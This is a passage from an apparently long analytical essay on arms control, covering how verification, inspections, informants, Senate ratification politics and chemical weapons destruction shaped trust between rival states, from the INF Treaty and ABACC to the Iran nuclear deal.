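The state hedges if upheaval raises the chance that its rival will cheat from 10% to 30%, and takes the risk if upheaval lowers that chance from 90% to 60%. In both cases, it still thinks its earlier opinion of the rival is probably right.

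Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. In a 2014 doctoral dissertation with the same title, she tested the argument on pairs of states and the agreements they made between 1816 and 2007. She measured volatility by changes of leader or cabinet and, separately, by demonstrations, riots or strikes. After she controlled for other influences, both made an agreement more likely. As she had predicted, the effect on monitoring depended on the states' previous relationship.

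This is evidence of a pattern, but other explanations are possible. An economic crisis, for instance, could both cause protests and make an arms race unaffordable. Volatility is also different from distrust. Americans' trust in Washington has been low for well over a decade, and a foreign government used to this learns nothing new from another bad poll. It would learn more from a change of president. But a rival that has just seen one government fall may also wonder how long the next will last.

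### What the missile inspectors were allowed to see

Vaynman's main example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and according to Russia Matters it was the first nuclear treaty between two countries to ban an entire class of weapons. The dispute began when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile with several warheads. NATO decided in 1979 to respond with new American missiles in Europe, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, and talks began in late 1981 (Brookings 2016).

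These missiles were harder to monitor than those in silos because they were small and their launchers could move at night, when satellites would miss them. In the first round of talks, the United States therefore asked for inspections at any time and in any place connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the round ended in 1983 without an agreement.

American officials did not know what to make of Mikhail Gorbachev when he became Soviet leader in 1985, and they were still unsure when the treaty was nearly finished. In September 1987, President Ronald Reagan's senior advisers met with him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate and how much verification the treaty needed. Soviet officials also had doubts. Memos written for Gorbachev in late 1986 discussed Reagan's falling popularity, his party's losses in that year's elections, and the Iran–Contra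 scandal over secret arms sales and illegal aid to Nicaraguan rebels.

Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. She has better evidence about Washington than about Moscow. She acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, and infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether a weakened Reagan had become serious about limiting weapons.

In their earlier joint article, Coe and Vaynman emphasise the inspections themselves. Gorbachev's colleagues concluded that the Soviet military opposed foreign inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so inspections might embarrass the generals but would not weaken the country much. Meanwhile, the Americans were growing nervous about their own demand for inspections, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA even recommended doing without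 inspections, and in 1986 Washington began to consider narrower ones.

Under the final terms, each country declared its missiles and the sites connected with them, and the other sent inspectors to check the declarations and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each could make short-notice visits to declared sites, up to 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years to check what left. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets watched one in Utah. In an interview published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012), a participant on the Soviet side recalled insisting on the Utah plant because any control had to be reciprocal.

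Votkinsk still made a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and its first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The Americans therefore used a scanner at the gate that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted one's design. This is a good model for a government that has legitimate secrets in the same building as the forbidden activity, because inspectors can check for that activity without seeing the rest of the factory.

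Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, because nobody had the right to search undeclared sites. That was probably tolerable because each country kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much. The treaty came into force in June 1988, and The Foreign Service Journal (2012) records that the last missiles were gone by 1991. The treaty later collapsed over an accusation of cheating, but only after the inspections had ended.

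The two explanations of the treaty fit together well. A new leader was willing to question what his generals told him, and the redesigned inspections were acceptable to him. A single case is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed. The case does show that a leader who distrusts his own military may have less to fear from inspectors than the military claims.

### How Argentina and Brazil inspected each other

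Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The new presidents inherited nuclear programmes that the military governments had greatly accelerated, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, but neither had promised to give up the option of building a bomb. Both had developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection, and in Brazil the armed forces ran a secret programme alongside the official one.

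Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at the Iguazú Falls in 1985, and Nuclear Engineering International credits them with starting the thaw by declaring that they intended to allow mutual inspections. They later showed each other sensitive enrichment plants. A joint group of diplomats and nuclear experts met regularly, exchanged information and worked out how the inspections would run.

Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, turned the plans into an institution. In September 1990, at an air force base in the Amazon region, Collor publicly sealed a deep shaft that the military had apparently dug for nuclear tests. Two months later he and Menem approved a common system of accounting for nuclear material. An agreement in July 1991 committed both countries to using nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to run the system. In December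 the two governments and ABACC signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that gave its inspectors a role as well.

Argentina and Brazil each report the nuclear material at their plants. Argentine inspectors compare Brazil's reports with what they find at its plants, and Brazilian inspectors do the same in Argentina. Since both countries face the same inspections, neither has much reason to make them needlessly intrusive.

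The arrangement also helped civilian presidents who were wary of their own nuclear establishments. A president who doubts what his navy or air force tells him gains a second source of information, because officers who might brush off his staff have to account for their uranium to a neighbouring country. Collor's sealing of the shaft shows that he wanted to be seen taking control. It is less clear how much this wariness led the presidents to choose inspections, because both also wanted better relations with their neighbour and easier access to foreign technology.

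Conditions were also unusually favourable. The two countries had settled a bitter dispute over dams in 1979, and Brazil had quietly helped Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982. According to Nuclear Engineering International, neither the public nor the scientists in either country saw any benefit in a nuclear arms race. There was therefore little incentive to cheat by working on weapons in secret.

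The case only partly supports Vaynman's argument. New governments did lead to a formal agreement, but relations had been improving even under the generals. Her argument also implies that states that already expect cooperation will choose light monitoring, but Argentina and Brazil chose inspections. Perhaps each president wanted to watch his own officials as well as his neighbour's.

Governments can also leave inspection entirely to a third party. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving it full access on condition that it reports only whether the state is complying. In principle this would remove the trade-off between transparency and security, but both sides must trust the inspectors to be competent and discreet. The UN teams in Iraq were supposed to be such a third party, but Saddam had good reason to doubt that they were. Argentina and Brazil combined each other's inspectors with international ones,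 so they did not have to rely completely on either group.

### Evidence that does not rest on the government's word

Inspections depend on a government's declarations and on its officials granting access. Scientists, exiles and whistle-blowers can sometimes supply evidence that depends on neither, though each of these sources has a weakness.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that by mid-July American scientists had installed about a dozen instruments there, creating the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. They wanted to show that a test ban could be monitored this way. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests the previous summer, and the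 Reagan administration was refusing to do the same.

Washington had also accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that the two countries had set for underground tests in 1974. Scientists estimate the size of an explosion from the vibrations it sends through the ground, and the hard rock under Semipalatinsk carries these better than the rock under the American site in Nevada. Anyone who treated the two sites alike would therefore have overestimated the Soviet explosions. On-site measurements helped scientists correct for this. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet–American Project"), the conclusion that the accusations were mistaken helped restart stalled talks. They see the project as proof that independent scientists can achieve what politicians cannot.

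The scientists do not deserve quite all the credit, because they could not have gone near the site without Soviet permission. Thomas Cochran, a member of the American group, said that it had received strong Soviet support. Once the instruments were in place, their readings did not depend on the Soviet government's honesty. A distrusted government that is innocent can gain credibility easily by allowing such monitoring, since foreign critics can collect the data and do the calculations themselves.

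Exiles can report on a government's secret facilities without its permission. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, independent analysts used satellite photographs to identify it as a uranium enrichment plant, and international inspectors visited in February 2003. Iran said its existing inspection agreement had not yet required it to declare the plant, because it had not brought any nuclear material there.

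American intelligence had probably been watching the site already, and the exiles may have got their information from a foreign intelligence service. They also wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, and several of their later accusations turned out to be wrong. Their 2002 announcement was still valuable because it named a place that others could check, by satellite and inspection, without having to trust the exiles.

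Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons, where he ran the department responsible for preventing foreign intelligence services from detecting its work. In 1991 and 1992 he told Moscow newspapers that the institute had developed a powerful new type of nerve agent, while his government was helping to negotiate a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The security service arrested him in October 1992. Prosecutors tried him in a closed court in early 1994 for revealing state secrets, but dropped the case that March after protests from scientists and human rights groups.

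His disclosure had surprisingly little effect on inspections, because other governments still have to act on what an informant tells them. Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the convention's lists of chemicals for governments to declare and inspectors to check did not include the new agents. The convention's members added them only in 2019, after someone used one in an attempted murder in Salisbury, England.

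### Whether distrust brings out more informants

A poll on trust in government would have revealed little about the informants in these cases, even though people who distrust their government might seem readier to expose it. The informants had very different motives. Hussein Kamel, who had designed Iraq's first deception, fled to Jordan in August 1995 after quarrels with Saddam's relatives over corruption and other matters. Iraqi officials who hid documents from the inspectors were often thinking of money. Mirzayanov objected to the weapons themselves.

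After defecting, Kamel told UN inspectors and American intelligence that Iraq had put biological agents into missile warheads and had tried to build a nuclear bomb in a hurry before the Gulf War. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraqi government did not know how much he would reveal, so it boxed up its hidden documents, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, but at the time the disclosure made Iraq look even better at deception than anyone had thought.

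Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons. This was true, but it received much less attention than his revelations about the past. Another informant, an Iraqi refugee in Germany code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Powell repeated this claim to the UN in February 2003, and Curveball later admitted that he had made it up. Analysts who were already sure that Iraq was hiding weapons believed Curveball more readily than Kamel. More informants will not help a distrusted government if its rivals listen only to those who accuse it.

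The chance of a leak also depends on how many people know the secret and how much they risk by telling it. Suppose 500 people know about a forbidden programme and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it each year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 39% a year. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the yearly figure falls to about 5%, and the cumulative chance of exposure takes ten years to reach 39%. A government can get the same reduction without increasing anyone's fear if it lets only 50 people know.

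In the earlier invented example, the watching state needed to detect about 21% of secret efforts that had not yet succeeded. If each period lasts a year, leaks alone would deter cheating in the first of these countries but would fall far short in the second. Distrust could make each person more willing to talk, but a government that knows its staff distrust it has reason to tell fewer of them the secret and threaten them more. The known cases cannot show which effect is stronger, because they leave out secrets that nobody exposed.

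A country's openness probably matters more than its people's distrust of the government. A person in an open country who learns of a violation can go to a newspaper, a court or a legislator, and may stay free afterwards. The CIA officer who reported the hidden toxin had official backing, but the pathologists in Sverdlovsk had to wait for the Soviet Union to fall before speaking. Mirzayanov worked on chemical weapons for years and spoke only once Moscow had newspapers willing to print the story, and he was still imprisoned for a time.

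Governments and inspectors can make speaking out safer. The UN resolution that sent inspectors back to Iraq in 2002 allowed them to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews. *Inspecting Iraq*, a pre-war Project Syndicate commentary, argued that most Iraqi scientists would have welcomed the chance to escape, and complained that the inspectors did not intend to use this power. The commentary assumed that the scientists had a weapons programme to describe. But an honest scientist would have had to say that there was none, and a suspicious interviewer could have attributed the denial to fear for relatives still in Iraq.

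Before anyone demands it, a distrusted government could exempt reports of treaty violations from its secrecy laws and let its scientists speak privately to international inspectors. An honest government would lose little, though some genuine secrets might leak, while one that planned to cheat would run a serious risk of exposure. A rival may therefore learn more from such a law than from another official denial, provided it can see that the government does not retaliate against people who use the law.

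Even when two rivals accept the same rules, one's violations may be more likely to come out. Journalists and legislators in the open country will reveal its lapses, while the closed country will appear compliant whether or not it cheats. In the example above, ten years without a leak would be strong evidence that the open country had no programme, because a programme there would have had less than a 1% chance of staying secret that long. In the closed country the chance would have been about 61%, so ten years without a leak would be weak evidence.

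## Winning approval at home and carrying the promise out

Before inspectors can visit, each country has to approve the agreement that lets them in. In the United States, the president negotiates and signs a treaty but cannot ratify it until two-thirds of the senators present consent. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee usually holds hearings first, some in secret, and the Senate can attach conditions to its consent. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty, so a president nearly always needs votes from the other party. Senators can also delay a treaty for years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but the Senate did not approve it until 1990, when nobody voted against it.

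Opponents at home can shape a treaty long before anyone votes on it. Military leaders have no vote, but senators listen to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. President John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Miller (1984) explains in *Politics over Promise* that Kennedy settled in 1963 for a treaty that still allowed underground tests because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs to support a complete ban and thought the Senate would reject one without their support. Nixon had a similar reason for not pursuing a ban on missiles with several warheads.

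Leaders of closed states also have to win support at home, though outsiders see less of it. Soviet officials privately told President Jimmy Carter's administration that their leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had "spilled political blood" to get an earlier arms accord accepted and could not easily abandon it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's new parliament gained the power to delay treaties.

An American president can avoid the need for a two-thirds vote in the Senate by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty. Nixon asked both chambers to approve the SALT I limits on missile launchers as an executive agreement, and the Senate voted for it 88–2 and the House 329–7. President Barack Obama never put the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme to the Senate as a treaty, and it would probably have failed there. But a later president can drop an executive agreement more easily than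 a treaty.

### Six votes and public trust

If public distrust prevented ratification, the Senate would have approved treaties readily in the early 1960s and hardly ever since. The table lists six votes, each with the nearest figure for the share of Americans who trusted the federal government always or most of the time.

| Treaty | Senate vote | President who signed it | Trust in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
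| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 80–19 in 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 77% in 1964 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, on missile defences | 88–2 in 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 54% in 1970, 36% at the end of 1974 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 93–5 in 1988 | Reagan, Republican | Had partly recovered from about 25% in 1980 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 74–26 in 1997 | George H. W. Bush, Republican | 31% in January 2001 |
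| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 48–51 in 1999 | Bill Clinton, Democrat | 31% in January 2001 |
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 71–26 in 2010 | Obama, Democrat | No higher than 29% |

A distrusted government can evidently get a treaty ratified. Public trust in the US government was at its highest around 1963, but nearly a fifth of the senators who voted opposed the test ban. By 1972 trust had fallen a long way, and only two senators opposed the missile defence treaty. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 and two years later rejected the comprehensive test ban, which fell 18 votes short. New START passed when trust was less than half its 1960s level.

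The three later votes were closer than the three earlier ones, which might suggest that distrust does some harm. But many other things changed over the same half-century, including how far apart the parties were, and six votes are too few to separate their effects from that of distrust. There are also exceptions. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, lists the main arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow since 1945, including START II, which passed by 87–4 in 1996, in the same decade as the test ban's defeat.

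The table also leaves out every agreement that a president abandoned for fear of losing, such as Kennedy's complete test ban. If distrust has most of its effect at that stage, the votes would not show it. They also don't show how many more senators would have supported New START if the public had trusted Washington. They show that a treaty can pass when trust is low, but little else.

### Why hawks find it easier

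The president's party seems to predict opposition better than the national trust figure does. In 33 Senate votes on security treaties between 1948 and 2020, the share of senators voting no was significantly higher under Democratic presidents. Kreps and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model and apply it to four treaties. They define hawks as politicians who will give up more domestic spending to gain an advantage over foreign rivals, and doves as those who will give up less. American doves are mostly Democrats.

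In the model, a politician's satisfaction is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f). Here m is the share of national resources spent on the military, f is the same share for the rival, and g, which is high for a hawk, is how much the politician values an international advantage.

In an invented example, both countries spend 20% and sign a treaty to cut this to 10%. The senator with the deciding vote has a g of 1.2, and the dovish president has a g of 0.3.

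| | No treaty | Both sides cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Dovish president | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Both politicians want the treaty if the rival will keep it. But the president wants it even if the rival cheats, because it gives an excuse to spend less. The senator therefore learns nothing about the rival from the president's signature. If the senator thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival will comply, the treaty is worth 1.38 to the senator, who votes no.

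Now suppose that the president has the same g as the senator. This president knows more about the rival than the senator does, and would sign only if the rival were going to comply. The senator can therefore infer from the signature that the rival will comply, so she values the treaty at 1.50 and votes yes. The terms and the rival are the same in both cases, but the senator has reason to trust only this president.

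A dove can overcome this with the help of an endorser, a legislator who specialises in defence and knows as much about the rival as the president does. Suppose the endorser shares the senator's values but belongs to the other party and would gain 0.15 from the president's defeat. The endorser would want a concession worth at least 0.05 to support a treaty that the rival will keep, and at least 0.25 to support one that the rival will break. Other senators who see the endorser accept a small concession can conclude that the treaty is safe, even though the endorser got something in return. Kreps and colleagues call the cost of such concessions the ratification premium. It is usually extra military spending on things the treaty does not cover.

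Real senators cannot tell so precisely what a colleague would demand in return for support, but two pairs of treaties fit the general idea. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. Nixon still won approval easily, after agreeing to military spending that he mostly wanted anyway. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, settled for a demand that any later treaty set equal limits. When Carter signed SALT II in 1979, Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

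Carter had already cancelled a bomber and called for the elimination of nuclear weapons. He sought support from Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues respected on defence. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 or 5% a year after inflation, rather than the 3% Carter had requested. Carter disliked the demand but agreed to about 4% in December. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August.

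The second pair is more alike. In 2002 President George W. Bush signed a treaty with Russia limiting each country's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. It had no inspections of its own and relied on an older treaty's. Senator John Kerry complained about this, but no senator voted against the treaty. Obama's New START set a limit of 1,550 and included new inspections, yet two-thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed it. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons, and after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections he raised this to $85 billion over ten years. Senator Jon Kyl, his first choice of endorser, still withdrew, and Obama had to turn to Senator Bob Corker.

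Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps that senators would have taken Bush's word but "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could". On his account, senators' distrust of Obama in particular hurt him, and a national poll would not have measured it. In a December 2010 poll, most Americans supported New START, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it.

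Four treaties are a small sample, and neither pair is perfectly matched. Relations with Moscow were much worse in 1979 than in 1972, and Russia had invaded Georgia between Bush's treaty and Obama's. The theory is also rather flexible, since an increase in spending counts as a concession when a dove agrees to it but as a preference when a hawk does. Senators who oppose a treaty because they are hawkish behave the same way as senators who want to embarrass the president, so the model cannot be used to tell how much of the opposition is sincere.

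A study compared 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, 15 that supported a treaty and nine that blocked or abandoned one, to find combinations of circumstances that always went with the same result. Democratic presidents succeeded with treaties that bound both sides equally, but failed when Americans thought the terms or the other side's conduct unfair. Republican presidents supported treaties during the Cold War, when the Senate had fewer strongly conservative members, and tended to reject or leave them once it had more.

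These combinations account for 21 of the 24 decisions, but a good fit is easy to get with so few cases for each combination. The comparison describes each decision by four yes-or-no conditions, which allow 16 combinations, and only ten of them occurred. Whether a treaty was fair is also partly a judgement made afterwards. SALT II counts as unfair because of the invasion of Afghanistan, which happened six months after Carter signed it. Still, the result is consistent with the view of Kreps and colleagues that Democratic presidents have less room for error, and it suggests that having a Republican president does not guarantee support for arms control.

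The ratification premium could also worry the rival. A country that promises to hold back on one weapon, then wins approval by spending heavily on others, has given up less than the treaty suggests. Kreps and colleagues leave the rival's reaction out of their model, but they note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending Carter and Obama offered. Moscow might have objected if the money had gone to something that could replace the forbidden weapon.

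### How much verification is enough

Senators who oppose a treaty often say that the other side could cheat undetected. If that is their real objection, more inspections should answer it. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that it often is not their real objection, and that people present how much verification a treaty needs as a technical question when it is a political judgement.

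American officials have applied very different verification standards to the Soviet Union. In the first decade of the Cold War, they wanted verification to be practically foolproof. In the 1960s, a group of strategists around Harvard and MIT argued for "adequate" verification, which had to reveal only violations large enough to matter militarily, and early enough for the United States to respond. Reagan's officials demanded "effective" verification, arguing that even minor cheating might give the Soviets an advantage. Each group's standard depended on what it believed about Soviet intentions and nuclear war, questions it could not settle with any monitoring instrument.

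In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. War on the Rocks points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

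If there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three visits would have a 3% chance of finding a single secret test, and seven visits a 7% chance. If ten of the tremors were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 27% and 53%. Inspectors would improve these odds by visiting the most suspicious sites. Someone who thought one secret test could be dangerous would still consider three or seven visits far too few, while someone who worried only about a long series of tests might accept either.

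The two governments gave up on banning underground tests and banned the rest. The dispute over inspections was one reason, but Miller's account of the Joint Chiefs suggests a complete ban might have failed in Washington even if Khrushchev had agreed to seven inspections.

Some opponents of treaties have used demands for verification to block them. According to Gallagher, some Reagan officials demanded on-site inspections because they were confident that the Soviet Union would refuse them. Her earlier dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990), found the same tactic in decades of talks on nuclear testing. Those talks ended with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily, so by then better monitoring could not have changed its position.

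In 1999, senators debating the nuclear test ban treaty argued about whether other countries could test in secret and whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests. Only 7% of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty. Gallagher believes that some of the others would have voted for it if a Republican president had negotiated it, and that some privately wanted the United States to stay free to test. Both claims are plausible but hard to prove, because senators with these motives would have made the same arguments as senators who sincerely feared cheating.

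Verification can still help even if her argument is right. The 1987 missile treaty, which included on-site inspections, passed easily. Inspections can win over senators who are undecided, or who have said publicly that they would accept a treaty with inspections. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* observes that technical problems stay solved once they are solved, but political progress can reverse almost overnight. A negotiator should therefore try to get sceptical legislators to say what evidence would satisfy them before the talks settle the terms. If they will not name any, exposing more of either side's secrets through extra inspections may win no support at home.

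It also helps if people can support a treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have generally had such support. The 1972 treaty on missile defences appealed to people who wanted disarmament, a stable balance or an American advantage, so they could vote for it without agreeing about the Soviet Union.

### When protest pushes a government towards restraint

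Public suspicion can also push a government into negotiations it would rather avoid or postpone. In the 1950s people in the United States and abroad protested against the radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. President Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control but more interested in other proposals, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that the protests led Eisenhower's administration to put a test ban at the top of the agenda. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, which had caused most of the alarm.

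In the early 1980s another movement called for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. Reagan's administration had wanted to finish a large programme of new weapons before negotiating. Under pressure from the movement, it began talks sooner and worked out its own proposals faster. The freeze never became American policy.

Knopf found the same pattern in both cases. Protesters could get a subject onto the agenda but had little influence over the terms once serious negotiations began. They could help again at the end by working with a president who wanted the Senate's approval. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) is a statistical study of American willingness to enter talks on long-range nuclear weapons during the Cold War. It found that protest made a significant difference after allowing for other influences. This is better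 evidence than two striking cases, though the number of decisions to study was limited, and frightening events abroad can produce both protests and talks.

People can protest a government's weapons policy while still trusting the government in general. The fallout protests took place when about three-quarters of Americans trusted Washington, so many of those who worried about fallout probably trusted the government on most other things. The freeze movement grew when trust was far lower. People seem to need a specific reason to doubt what their government is doing with a particular weapon.

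The size of the majority matters as well. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 opinion surveys with American decisions on four arms control initiatives between 1945 and 1980. Positions with less than 50% support rarely influenced the government. Those with 60 to 69% influenced it even when powerful officials disagreed, and those with 70 to 79% also discouraged politicians from challenging the decision. Graham drew these thresholds from the cases they describe, so they may not hold elsewhere. He also found that people knew roughly twice as much about nuclear weapons as about arms control talks. A large majority may therefore count for less if hardly anyone follows the subject, as with New START.

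The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament campaigns are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. A dictatorship might then wait for its rival's citizens to win concessions for it. This is a fair objection to unilateral disarmament but a weaker one to negotiated limits. The 1963 treaty bound both countries, and if Knopf is right that protesters had little influence over terms, they could not easily have forced their own side to accept bad ones.

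### Destroying the chemical weapons

Once a government ratifies a treaty, other people have to carry out its promise, sometimes over decades and near people's homes. The United States had about 30,600 tons of chemical weapons at the end of the Cold War, according to Vergun's *DOD celebrates safe destruction of its last chemical agents*. Congress had ordered their destruction in 1986, before any treaty required it, and the Army started work in 1990 on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. By 2012 the Army had also finished at six sites on the mainland, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* records.

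That left depots near Pueblo in Colorado and Richmond in Kentucky. The Army had planned to burn the weapons, but people living nearby did not trust it to do so safely. Craig Williams, who headed the citizens' advisory commission in Kentucky, told Rozei (2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*) that the main difficulty had been persuading the military to give up a method it had chosen "with no public input". The residents wanted the government to keep its promise to destroy the weapons, but by a method they could accept.

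In 1996 Congress set up a programme to find and test alternatives to burning. It led to the use of neutralisation, which breaks down the poison chemically. At Pueblo, microbes then treated what was left. Workers at both sites also destroyed some munitions by exploding them in sealed chambers.

Williams's commission in Kentucky and its counterpart in Colorado gave residents a standing way to deal with the programme. Both commissions stayed involved until the end, though their concerns changed. By then Irene Kornelly, who headed the Colorado commission, was worried about how closing the plant would affect jobs. People who had at first resisted the Army's plans now had a stake in the work.

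The Chemical Weapons Convention gave the United States ten years from 1997 to finish destroying its chemical weapons. It missed that date, and after extensions the final deadline became 30 September 2023. Pueblo did not begin destroying its 2,613 tons of mustard agent until March 2015, and the Kentucky plant did not begin on its 523 tons until June 2019. Pueblo finished on 22 June 2023, and workers in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon, a rocket filled with sarin nerve agent, on 7 July. PBS's *U.S. destroys last of its declared chemical weapons* (2023) quotes Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader and a senator for Kentucky, saying the country had "finally fulfilled our promise".

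The two depots held only about a tenth of the original stockpile but took eleven years longer than the rest, partly because of local opposition and partly because the Army had to design, build and test two complicated plants. John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, estimated that the whole programme cost around $40 billion, in Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023). That is about $1.3 million a ton. It isn't clear how much cheaper the Army's original plan would have been, since lawsuits or an accident could have stopped the burning altogether.

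The delay also hurt the United States diplomatically. American officials worried that Iran, Syria and Russia would call it a hypocrite. The charge would have had some merit, since a country that still holds thousands of tons of poison gas has a very short breakout time, whatever the reason for the delay.

Russia had more to destroy, roughly 40,000 tonnes, and finished sooner, declaring the work complete in September 2017. In March 2018, someone tried to murder a former Russian spy in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of the nerve agents that Mirzayanov had exposed. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility.

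The OPCW (2023), which runs the convention's inspections, has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that its members declared. Its inspectors could confirm that Russia had destroyed its declared stock without learning whether it had an undeclared one. The Novichok agents were not on the convention's lists at the time, but states were still forbidden to keep them as weapons, because the convention bans any toxic chemical held for that purpose.

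A rival needs some way to tell a late government from a cheating one, since both can still have forbidden weapons after the deadline. The United States had told inspectors what it had and where, so they could watch the stock shrink, and it asked for more time instead of claiming to have finished. Foreigners could also check the reason for the delay without relying on the Army, because Congress had passed the law on alternatives publicly and residents willingly explained their objections to reporters. None of this evidence exists for an undeclared stock. A government might still invent local opposition as an excuse to keep its weapons, but it would have trouble explaining why the stock never shrank or why residents had never heard of the dispute.

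A distrusted government can reduce the damage from missing a deadline by planning for delay. It could promise to put the weapons under inspectors' seals within months, which requires little local consent, and set a later date for destroying them. It should also ask residents about the destruction method before agreeing to that date. The Army chose a method before asking residents and had to change its plans at two sites after the treaty's timetable had begun.

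## Keeping the promise credible through changes of government and accusations of cheating

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 set limits meant to last between ten and 25 years. The United States abandoned the deal less than three years later, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step. By December 2026 the United States had bombed Iran in two successive years, and inspectors could not say what had happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

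### What each side gave up

Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift sanctions. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) puts Iran's earlier stock at about 10,000 kg. For ten years, Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium-235, and all of them had to be of an old design.

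The aim was to keep Iran's breakout time, here meaning the time needed to make enough uranium for one bomb, at a year or more for the first ten years. By a rough calculation, turning natural uranium into 25 kg of bomb material takes about 4,800 separative work units, the measure engineers use for enrichment. Each old centrifuge supplies about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need a little over a year. Starting from the permitted 300 kg would save two or three months, though Iran would also need time to reconnect the machines. A stock enriched to 60% is far more dangerous because only about 1% of the work remains, which the same centrifuges could finish in under a week.

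Inspectors could monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its centrifuge factories for 20, so a secret bomb programme would have needed secret sources of uranium and centrifuges. They could also ask to visit undeclared sites, which the 1987 missile treaty had not allowed.

Iran's concessions were mostly physical, while the American ones were mostly paperwork. Iran dismantled more than 13,000 centrifuges and put them in monitored storage. It also disabled the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium, the other main bomb material. The American president suspended sanctions largely by signing waivers that he had to keep renewing.

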